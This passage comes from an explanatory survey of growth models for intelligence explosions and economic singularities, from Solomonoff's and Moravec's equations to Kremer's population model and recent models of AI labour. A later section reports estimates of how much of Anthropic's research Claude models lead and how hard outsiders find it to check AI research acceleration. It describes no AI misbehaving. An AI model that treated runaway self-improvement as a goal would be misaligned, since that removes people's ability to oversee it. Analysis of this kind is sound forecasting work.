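He didn't expect the infinity to happen, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He instead predicted a community at least 100 times as large, and compared the effect to developing relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and large computers in a single year.

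But for the community to grow a hundredfold, computing must become 8,700 times cheaper in under eleven years, which is about thirteen halvings. Solomonoff called the continued fall in price the critical assumption. He thought that technologies already in sight could sustain it for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only past performance to go on. The next row of the table is much harder to believe, because the community grows from 100 to 1,000 in 38 days while the price of computing halves about every six days. Nobody could design a chip, build a factory for it and install the product in six days, so the minimum generation time discussed earlier would take effect well before this point.

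### If each halving takes more work

In Solomonoff's second equation, each halving of the price of computing takes the same amount of research, equal to four years of work by the original community. Ord pointed out that, in practice, sustaining Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computing, has taken more and more researchers and capital.

Dividing the right-hand side by a power of x allows for this:

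(log x)′ = AC/x^b

Each halving now takes 2^b times as much research as the one before. The same steps as above give A(C² − 1)/2 = R(x^(1+b) − 1)/(1 + b). When C is large, x grows in proportion to C^(2/(1+b)). Since C′ = Rx, the returns exponent φ is 2/(1 + b).

| b | Work per halving, relative to the one before | φ | Blow-up when R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | year 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.6 | year 16 |
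| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | year 26 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 1.05 | year 147 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | never |

At b = 1 the equations become C′ = Rx and x′ = AC, and both quantities eventually grow exponentially at a rate of √(AR), here 13.2% a year. With b above 1, growth is eventually slower than any exponential.

Solomonoff's model still reaches infinity under quite severe diminishing returns, as long as each halving takes less than twice the work of the last. But the date depends heavily on b. A confident estimate that b lies between 0.5 and 1 still allows any date from year 26 onwards, or none at all.

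In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, a better return than his equations allow. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which are slow, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they held. He also thought his figure for brain-equivalent hardware might be three to ten times too low, and that the two corrections would partly cancel. He didn't put either correction into the equations. The hardware correction would only shift the starting date, but better communication inside large machines could change φ.

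### Moravec's humans and computers

Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models world knowledge X and computer speed V, leaving out money. Each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor, so V = e^X. Moravec then asked who produces the knowledge.

If a constant number of people produce knowledge without help from computers, X′ = 1. Knowledge then grows linearly, and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

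If computers do all the work at a rate proportional to their speed, X′ = V. Since V′ = e^X X′, this gives V′ = V², the hyperbolic equation with φ = 2. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and the speed goes to infinity as t approaches zero. Ord explained Solomonoff's idea with a story that has the same mathematics. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, researchers running on the faster computers need one year for the second and half a year for the third, and all the doubling times add up to four years.

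Moravec thought a mixture was the most realistic case, with people working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. In that case, X′ = 1 + V and V′ = V + V², with the solution V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), again for negative t.

The mixed solution is easier to compare with real research because the computers' share of the work, V/(1 + V), equals e^t. This share therefore doubles in each period in which people alone would have doubled computer speed.

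| Doubling periods before the blow-up | Computers' share of the work | Pace of research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 15 |
| 0 | 100% | no finite value |

If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then four years before computer speed becomes infinite, research is only a third faster than it would be with people alone. An observer looking only at the pace of progress would see little reason for excitement at that point. Research reaches twice the human-only pace two years before the end.

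### How much feedback is enough

Moravec soon decided that V = e^X was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations, such as a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit, each of which multiplies the benefit of the others. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing body of knowledge also takes computing power.

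He tried weaker relationships between V and X, but X still reached infinity in finite time when he replaced e^X with exp(√X), or even with exp(X^(1/4)). If computers do all the work and X starts at zero, this takes 1 unit of time in the original version, 2 with the square root and 24 with the fourth root. He got exponential growth instead only when he made V proportional to X.

V = X² grows much more slowly than any of these, but it still makes knowledge infinite in a finite time. Moravec justified it by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With people contributing as before, X′ = 1 + X² and X = tan t, which reaches infinity at t = π/2. Sandberg described these weakened versions as concave functions of X, but that can't be right. A concave function grows at most linearly, and if speed grows linearly with knowledge, then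 knowledge grows at most exponentially, which is too slow to reach infinity in a finite time.

In 1999 Moravec had found the territory between V = X and V = X² too hard to analyse. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, settled it by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n:

x′ = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

Here φ − 1 is 1/n and the initial growth rate is 1, so the formula t* = 1/(r(φ − 1)) from the previous section gives a blow-up at t = n. The full solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n. The blow-up occurs at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1, and t = 100 for 1.01. As n increases, the blow-up comes later and the solution approaches e^t, but the blow-up still occurs at a finite time for every finite n.

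Moravec then looked for the exact border between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that does not, which led him to the equations with logarithms described earlier. In those equations too, raising the last factor to the power (n + 1)/n makes growth reach infinity at t = n.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used almost the same variables but arrived at a curve that does not become infinite in finite time. In Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁X, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, X′ = c₂V. Together these give X′ = c₁c₂X, so knowledge grows exponentially.

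Kurzweil agreed with Moravec that innovations usually multiply computing power. Moravec built this into his equations, while Kurzweil used a linear assumption that he called conservative. Kurzweil also worked out the case where knowledge grows at the rate C^X and noted that it produces an infinity.

No observation can settle whether Moravec or Kurzweil related computing power (V) to knowledge (X) correctly, because nobody has a unit for knowledge that is independent of the computers it leads to. X can be defined as the logarithm of V, as Moravec in effect did, or as proportional to V. Their models can be compared by observation only after X is eliminated. In Moravec's version with computers alone, V′ = V², so the percentage growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to computing power itself. In Kurzweil's first version, V′ = c₁c₂V, so the percentage growth rate is constant.

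Kurzweil's own data lie between these, though much closer to the second. He found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end, and he fitted a curve in which $1,000 buys this many calculations per second:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, computing became about 250 trillion times cheaper between 1900 and 2000, while its percentage growth rate rose 3.4-fold. If a power law had produced both changes, φ would have been about 1.04. Computers helping to design computers can't account for all of this small excess over 1, because spending on the industry also rose. The history rules out Moravec's version with computers alone, but it is weak evidence against his mixed version, in which the computers' contribution hardly affects the pace until the last few doublings.

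Kurzweil attributed the rising growth rate to spending. He assumed that the resources N devoted to computing grow at a steady exponential rate, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to the product of N and V:

X′ = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) X

The percentage growth rate of X is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Adding it up over time gives the double exponential:

X = X₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

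Kurzweil's earlier essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) has the same model but a faulty solution. As printed, the formula simplifies to exp(kt²), whose growth rate rises only linearly. The survey reproduces a similar expression, but the 2005 version is correct.

### Making the resources depend on progress

Kurzweil's N is exogenous, meaning that it follows a fixed path whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg couldn't see why N would be fixed. If knowledge makes the economy richer, there should be more money for computers, and he observed that such feedback would produce a blow-up.

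If N is proportional to X^m, then X′ is proportional to X^(1+m), so φ is 1 + m and any positive m produces an infinity. If knowledge starts out growing at 50% a year, it becomes infinite after 2 years with m = 1 and after 20 years with m = 0.1. Even when spending responds this weakly to knowledge, growth reaches infinity in finite time, unlike Kurzweil's curve. Sandberg overstated this slightly when he wrote that any positive feedback would produce an infinity. If N rises only as 1 + log X, then X′ = (1 + log X)X, which gives Moravec's double exponential without an infinity.

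Kurzweil's verbal statement of the law of accelerating returns supports Sandberg's objection. According to the law, as a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to improving it. In the equation, however, resources grow at the same rate whether or not there is any progress.

Sandberg quoted a 2003 exchange in which Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed the mathematics. Moravec's examples had shown that any exponent above 1 produces an infinity. Kurzweil thought it hard to justify theoretically that knowledge grows at a rate equal to its size raised to a power above 1. He looked for a reason why the exponent should be exactly 1, with only an extra logarithmic factor, and offered an argument from networks. If the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises by much less than double. If the value to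 each user is proportional to log n, the total value of a network of n users is proportional to n log n. He rejected Metcalfe's formula, in which the total is proportional to n².

Applied to knowledge, this gives X′ = X + X log X, so X grows as a double exponential without an outside supply of resources. This answers Sandberg's objection better than the model with N does, but the step from networks to knowledge is weak. Kurzweil's argument is about a network's value to its users, and he gave no reason why knowledge should produce new knowledge at a rate equal to that value. Solomonoff, also thinking about communication, had concluded that the parts of a large machine would help each other far more than a group of human colleagues can.

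Kurzweil's two other reasons were that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and that he believed the trends matched a double exponential. Tests by Nagy and colleagues give little support to the second reason, since a hyperbola fitted most of their long-run trends better. A hyperbola with the same growth rates as Kurzweil's curve in 1900 and 2000 would reach infinity in about 2042.

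The argument from finite matter also counts against Kurzweil's own double exponential curve. On his fit, $1,000 would buy 10^100 calculations per second by about 2138, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kurzweil accepted that growth would meet physical limits within a couple of centuries and used the double exponential for the period before then. He could have used a hyperbola for that period too, so finite resources are no reason to prefer the double exponential, though it is a reasonable guess about the data.

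### Speed, knowledge and intelligence

Solomonoff's C is the number of researchers, Moravec's V is a speed, and X in both Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations is a stock of knowledge. None of these variables measures how capable the best mind is, which is what Good's intelligence explosion was about. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists larger brains, faster brains and better mind designs as things the self-improvement loop could produce, and the early equations cover only the first two.

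Suppose that the researchers in Moravec's computers-only model are programs running on the computers they improve. Since X′ = V, the knowledge gained over any period equals the computation done in it. A simulated researcher whose sense of time kept pace with the hardware would therefore experience a long career of steady progress, and knowledge would become infinite in a finite time only as measured by outside clocks. To that researcher, the rest of the world would seem to slow down, with each laboratory experiment or delivery of parts taking longer than the last.

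This would still matter to people outside, who would receive centuries of research in an afternoon. But Ord doubted that an unlimited supply of ordinary research would automatically amount to superintelligence. AI developers have made much of their recent progress by training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he thought progress might level off where no such check exists. A system with unlimited computing power might then solve every problem with a checkable answer and still be worse than people at others.

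### AI labour as computing times efficiency

Recent models avoid measuring intelligence by counting research labour. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas:

X′ = δL^λ X^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity, a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so with λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 62%. The exponent β is positive and accounts for good ideas getting harder to find as X rises. With a constant number of researchers, this equation has φ = 1 − β, which is below 1, so X cannot grow even exponentially.

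Ord described how a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gets explosive growth out of this unpromising start. They consider AI that can do research as well as a person, and let X be its computational efficiency. The same computers can run twice as many AI researchers when each one needs half the computing power. If K is the amount of computing power available for research, the labour is L = KX, and substituting this gives:

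X′ = δK^λ X^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, φ is 1 + λ − β. The blow-up happens if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers made possible by each efficiency gain more than offset the growing difficulty of the next gain. Solomonoff's model with diminishing returns has the same threshold. In that model, λ is 1, b replaces β, and the blow-up no longer happens once b reaches 1.

If efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and λ is 0.7, the blow-up comes after 5 years with β = 0.5, after 20 years with β = 0.65, and never with β = 0.75. The exponent depends on the difference between λ and β, so their errors add up. If the estimates λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 could each be wrong by ±0.1, λ − β could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the blow-up could come in as little as 2.5 years or never. Any estimate of the returns to AI research has this practical difficulty.

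The feedback also speeds up growth below the threshold. If λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so that φ is 0.7, and the supply of computing power grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows exponentially at λ/(β − λ), or 2.3, times that rate. If human researchers did all the work and their number grew at the same rate as the computing power, efficiency would grow at only λ/β, or 0.7, times that rate. Automating the research therefore more than triples the long-run growth rate of efficiency, but efficiency doesn't become infinite in finite time.

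This analysis covers only efficiency. Ord called the result an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, and regarded it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent. But the analysis could also overstate growth, because the substitution L = KX treats labour as the only input to research. If researchers also need computers to run experiments, ten times as many researchers sharing the same computers will each have a tenth of the computing power.

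Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that shorten the training of their successors. In Ord's account of their work, a long enough series of such improvements would reduce the time per generation towards zero and could produce unlimited AI labour by a finite date. Eth and Davidson didn't suggest that the series could continue indefinitely in practice.

### How much AI research AI does now

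Solomonoff's model starts from the point when machines can do the work of computer scientists. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its Claude models do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, was at least a collaborator on over 90% of it, and did none of it fully autonomously.

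Anthropic defined "led" using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Having a company's model rate its own contribution is not ideal, but the rise since February is too large for small rating errors to explain.

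Claude's share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, much faster than the computers' share rises in Moravec's mixed model. That share doubles once per doubling period, so the same rise would take 4.7 periods, or more than nine years if people alone double computer speed every two years. The model's table puts the infinity about two doubling periods away at 26%, but this difference in speed means the estimate can't be applied to Claude. The share of tasks that AI leads can jump when a new model becomes just reliable enough for people to stop doing the work themselves. Similarly, machines in Sandberg's linear takeover pass the whole human range within a few years while improving at a constant rate.

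The pace of research is closer to what the equations describe. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that it was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would take 74% as long and run 1.35 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's judgement.

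To estimate φ, researchers would have to see how the speed-up changes as the AI systems improve, and whether each improvement takes more work than the last, so a single measurement of the speed-up isn't enough, even if it's accurate. Outsiders will find this hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it.

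## Economic models in which more people produce more ideas

In Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, better computers speed up research by doing more of it. Economists have studied an older loop, in which better technology feeds more people and some of those people improve the technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop simply enough to test it against a million years of population estimates. The model relies on the nonrivalry of ideas: one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million, so a larger population can have more inventions without each person benefiting less from them.

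### Kremer's three assumptions

Sandberg gave the model in the form used by Johansen and Sornette. Y is total output, L is the population and A is the level of technology. The first equation gives output:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Y₀ is a constant, and α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land, whose supply is fixed. With α = 1/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, because twice as many people work the same land.

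The second equation comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until people can only just support themselves. It fixes output per person at a subsistence level ȳ:

Y/L = ȳ

The third gives the speed of technical progress:

A′ = BLA

Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Each invention improves technology, A, by a percentage of its current level, so A also appears on the right side of the equation. The constant B measures how inventive people are.

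Dividing the first equation by L and setting the result equal to ȳ gives Y₀A^(1−α)L^(−α) = ȳ, and therefore:

L = (Y₀/ȳ)^(1/α) A^((1−α)/α)

With α = 1/3, the exponent of A is 2, so doubling the level of technology allows the same land to support four times as many people. If L is proportional to a power of A, its percentage growth rate is that power times the growth rate of A:

L′/L = [(1−α)/α] A′/A = [(1−α)/α] BL

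Multiplying by L gives the final equation:

L′ = [B(1−α)/α] L²

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. A population that starts at L₀ becomes infinite after α/(B(1−α)L₀) years, and technology becomes infinite at the same time. Kremer mentioned this singularity only in a footnote, where he wrote that falling birth rates prevent it.

### Why the model blows up so easily

Kremer's third equation assumes that each inventor improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. A more general version is A′ = BLAᵠ. With φ = 1 this is Kremer's equation, with φ = 0 each inventor adds a fixed amount to A, and with φ below 0 inventors add less and less as A rises. Since L is proportional to A^((1−α)/α), the speed of progress is proportional to A^(φ + (1−α)/α). Technology therefore reaches infinity in finite time if:

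φ + (1−α)/α > 1

With α = 1/3, any φ above −1 is enough. Suppose that φ is 0 and technology doubles. The land now supports four times as many people, and they improve technology four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice the improvement of the last, so at four times the speed it takes half the time, which again leads to a blow-up.

The result is very different if the population doesn't respond to technology. With a fixed population, the equation is A′ = gAᵠ, and A blows up only if φ is above 1. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, analyzed the case where the population grows at a constant rate n. If φ is below 1, technology eventually grows at the rate n/(1 − φ). If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate of technology itself rises exponentially.

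| Population | Condition for a blow-up | Technology if φ = 0 and α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows technology immediately | φ + (1−α)/α > 1 | Infinite at a finite date |
| Grows at a constant rate n | φ > 1 | Eventually grows at rate n |
| Fixed | φ > 1 | Grows in a straight line |

The model therefore blows up so easily because it assumes that population keeps up with technology, however fast technology grows. Real populations can't do this. If a population can grow by at most 4% a year, for example, it stays below an exponential curve however much food there is, and technology can blow up only if φ is above 1. With α = 1/3, a limit on how fast people can have children raises the threshold for φ from −1 to 1. Kremer called instantaneous population adjustment unrealistic, and thought it a good approximation only while technology was changing slowly.

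### A million years of population growth

If the model is right, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. His population figures came from archaeology for the distant past, from sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for later centuries, and mostly from the United Nations after 1920. In a straight-line fit, the growth rate in per cent a year was 0.524 times the population in billions. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

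| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | 0.524% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0021% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
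| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The match is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't give a reliable date for the blow-up. With the coefficient of 0.524, population becomes infinite in about 2023 if the model starts from the population of 1960. Starting from the population of AD 1, it becomes infinite in the 1120s, and starting from that of 10,000 BC, not until about AD 37,700. Getting the prehistoric growth rate wrong by a factor of two adds only a tiny error to the fit, but over thousands of years it moves the date enormously.

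Population growth was accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution. It averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. When Kremer estimated the power of population to which the growth rate is proportional, he got values between about 0.9 and 1.4, all of which imply a blow-up, though he warned that these estimates were imprecise. The statistical link between population and its growth rate was also weaker over some stretches of history, and in one version of the test it stopped being significant for three periods after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

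Estimates of prehistoric population are very uncertain. Kremer argued that random errors would work against his model, because an estimate that is too low at one date makes the growth that follows look too high. He found similar results in three other data sets, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.82. Agreement with more recent series is weaker evidence because some of them share data with Kremer's. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used estimates before 1500 draw heavily on the same atlas that Kremer used, and Bradford De Long's estimates of world output use Kremer's population figures.

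Even perfect data on world population wouldn't show that people caused the acceleration. With α = 1/3, the equation A′ = gA³, in which the number of people has no effect on progress, gives exactly the same population history. Kremer rejected this possibility because productivity had roughly doubled since the Second World War. Under this equation, it should then have been growing eight times as fast, but nothing like that had happened. He acknowledged that the returns could have been much higher in the past, but considered this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

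### Four regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test distinguishes better between the two explanations. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have had better technology by the time Europeans restored contact around 1500. If progress doesn't depend on population, land area should make no difference.

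| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set B) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, all of which the mainland had, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The chance of four regions falling into this order at random is one in 24. Kremer also included the much smaller Flinders Island, whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. With five regions, the chance falls to one in 120.

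This is reasonable evidence that the number of people matters, but there are only four or five regions, and they also differed in climate, soil, and the plants and animals available for farming. The comparison supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports the equation. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to make the effect of population more than six times as strong as in his world data, and the model still gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. With those settings, the Old World's population would have become infinite in about 1573. Kremer called the assumptions behind the calculation "heroic" and suggested several corrections, including a larger population in 10,000 BC.

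One objection is that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive. Kremer answered that ideas cross borders. Belgium was richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it could use technology invented elsewhere, not because Belgians had invented more. He also took into account that poor people have less chance to invent. If a country's population rises for reasons other than better technology, income per person falls, and total invention might fall too. In the long run, however, income per person in his model stays at subsistence, so each person's inventiveness stays the same while the population grows.

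### Knowledge and capital together

An economy might also reach infinity without more people, if knowledge and equipment build each other up. Johansen and Sornette took a model of this kind from a textbook by the economist David Romer. (The survey credits it to a 1996 physics paper, apparently by mistake.) K is the stock of capital, such as machines and laboratories, and both the population and the share of output that people invest are fixed:

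A′ = bAᵠKᶜ

K′ = sA^(1−α)K^α

The exponent c measures how much research benefits from more capital, and b and s are constants. In this model, α is capital's share of production instead of land's.

Suppose that φ = 0.6, c = 0.5 and α = 1/3. Knowledge would grow only as t^2.5 if capital stayed fixed, and capital would grow only as t^1.5 if knowledge stayed fixed. But when both double, the economy adds capital twice as fast and knowledge 2^1.1, or about 2.14, times as fast. The percentage growth rate of capital stays the same while the rate for knowledge rises slightly, and the faster growth of knowledge then speeds up the growth of capital.

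Knowledge and capital together have increasing returns in research, and both reach infinity at the same finite date, if:

φ + c > 1

(Sandberg wrote this as θ + β > 1.) This condition means that doubling both the knowledge and the capital that researchers use must more than double the speed at which they add to knowledge. With a fixed stock of capital, a blow-up would require φ > 1, but when capital grows too, the model can blow up even if knowledge by itself has diminishing returns. Johansen and Sornette also let the population grow along with capital and got a blow-up however low φ was, but only because their equation sets no upper limit on how fast people can multiply.

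### When parents have fewer children

The social scientist Andrey Korotayev and colleagues let population take time to adjust. In the notation used above, their model is:

L′ = p(qA − L)L

A′ = BLA

The land can support qA people, and the population L grows at the rate p(qA − L), which is faster the further it is below that limit. The population's share of the limit settles at p/(p + B), so it never catches up. Population and technology still reach infinity because the growth rate has no upper limit.

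Heylighen reported in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that the model explained over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. Figures like this depend mostly on the last few centuries, when the population was largest. After 1962 the model failed, because growth slowed while technology continued to improve.

Kremer had predicted a slowdown in the fuller version of his model. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income rises above subsistence. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children, but beyond some level they have fewer, partly because higher wages make parents' time more valuable. Population growth then peaks and declines. The feedback that drove the acceleration thus ends it by raising incomes until birth rates fall, without any shortage of food or land.

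Heylighen argued that the loop hasn't stopped. He compared the change to a shift in biology from having many short-lived offspring to investing heavily in a few. Healthier and better-educated people invent more, and their inventions pay for more health and education, so hyperbolic growth could continue in technology and in what he called human potential. He collected forecasts that placed a singularity around 2040, but didn't want to put much emphasis on the date.

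Economists describe a similar trade-off between population size and education. In Oded Galor's theory, as Naudé (2026) summarises it in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, technical progress depends on both. When progress becomes fast enough, schooling becomes so valuable that parents choose to have fewer children and educate them more.

Heylighen's shift has some support from American figures, which show that investment per person rose. According to Jones (2002), less than 25% of adults had completed high school in 1940 and more than 80% had by 1993, while the share of workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. But the share of people who finish school can't exceed 100%, and years of education can't rise forever, so this kind of investment can't replace population growth indefinitely. His argument also implies that progress should have kept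 accelerating as education and research expanded, which researchers can check.

### What more research has bought

The growth models popular when Jones wrote *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) used Kremer's φ = 1, so more researchers should have meant faster growth. Jones found that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not increased. He proposed φ < 1 instead, and both he and Kremer pointed out that Kremer's population data also allow this.

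Other economists defended φ = 1 by arguing that researchers had spread across more products. Each product would have about as many researchers as before and would improve at the same rate. Jones objected in 1998 that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products rises more slowly, growth still accelerates, and if it rises faster, growth again depends on population growth.

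Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at individual products to settle the question. They defined research productivity as the growth rate that researchers achieve divided by the number of researchers, which should stay constant if φ = 1. In computer chips, the number needed to double the density of transistors every two years was more than 18 times as high as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version by Bloom and colleagues gives these annual declines:

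| Area | Fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | about 5% |
| Individual companies, on average | about 10% |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the whole economy, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. This economy-wide fall suggests that new kinds of product did not make up for diminishing returns in old ones. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviewed this work together with evidence from other papers and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

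These numbers give a rough value for φ if twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Research productivity is then proportional to A^(φ−1), so it falls at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Economists usually measure productivity as output from a given amount of inputs, which in Kremer's equations is proportional to A^(1−α). With α = 1/3, A therefore grows 1.5 times as fast as productivity. If productivity grew by 2% a year, A grew by 3%, and a 5.1% annual fall in research productivity implies φ is about −0.7. If productivity grew by 1.5% a year, φ is about −1.3.

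Both estimates of φ are far below 1, the threshold for a blow-up when the population is fixed or grows at a limited rate. They are also much too low for the model with capital, in which c would have to be above 1.7 or 2.3. Doubling the equipment would then have to make research at least three times as fast, which is hard to believe. Kremer's model, if population follows technology immediately, blows up only when φ is above −1. That threshold lies between the two estimates, so the outcome depends on a half-point difference in productivity growth. Modern research may also be a poor guide to returns in the Stone Age.

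Bloom's figures don't fit easily with Kremer's history. Kremer combined his population data with productivity growth of 2% and population growth of 1% a year in modern research economies. In the notation used here, this gave φ = 0.6, with ideas rising in proportion to population to the power 1.2. But in Bloom's figures research effort has grown faster than population, by 4.3% a year, because a rising share of people do research. With that figure in place of 1%, ideas would have to rise in proportion to the number of researchers to the power 3.5, so doubling their number would produce more than eleven times as many ideas. It seems more likely that returns have changed over time, or that research spending leaves out many of the farmers and craftsmen who made earlier inventions.

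Diminishing returns make falling birth rates more serious for future progress. With φ = −0.7, if research effort grew by only 1% a year, productivity growth would eventually settle at about 0.4%. If effort stopped growing, productivity growth would fade towards zero. Countries can keep raising the share of their workers in research for a long time, but eventually they run out of workers to move.

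The returns in computer chips are much better. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In the version of Solomonoff's model with diminishing returns, this gives b = 0.19, well below the threshold of 1. If computing per dollar had the same returns as density, the blow-up in the earlier example with R = 0.1 would come between year 11 and year 16.

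## Economic models in which minds can be copied

Kremer's loop between population and technology weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children. Machines that could do human work might restore it, because owners could build more of them whenever one earned more than it cost. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributed the acceleration of economic growth over the past ten thousand years to a similar loop, and considered whether AI could push annual growth in world output above 30% by 2100.

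Economists commonly write output as:

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Suppose α is 1/3 and an economy has 300 units of capital and 100 workers. It produces 100 units a year and invests 20 of them. In the first year capital grows by 6.7%, but output grows by only 2.2% because the same workers share the extra equipment. Each further unit of capital adds less than the one before, so after a century output growth has fallen to 0.4% a year.

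Now suppose a factory can build an artificial worker for 6 units. At that price, workers and equipment both give investors a return of 11% a year, so investors keep buying them in the same proportion. L is then always a third of K, and the equation reduces to Y = aAK, where a is a constant. Output still grows by 2.2% in the first year, but now it keeps growing at that rate every year, even if technology never improves.

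This is ordinary exponential growth, with φ = 1. Growth speeds up only if A, the level of technology, rises. In the fourth column of the table, technology improves by 1% a year for reasons outside the economy. In the last column, it improves because the economy grows, and each doubling of capital raises A by 37%.

| Year | Human workers | Manufactured workers | Manufactured workers, A rises 1% a year | Manufactured workers, A rises with capital |
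|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 125 | 140 | 140 |
| 50 | 180 | 304 | 697 | 933 |
| 80 | 213 | 592 | 3,390 | 17,900 |
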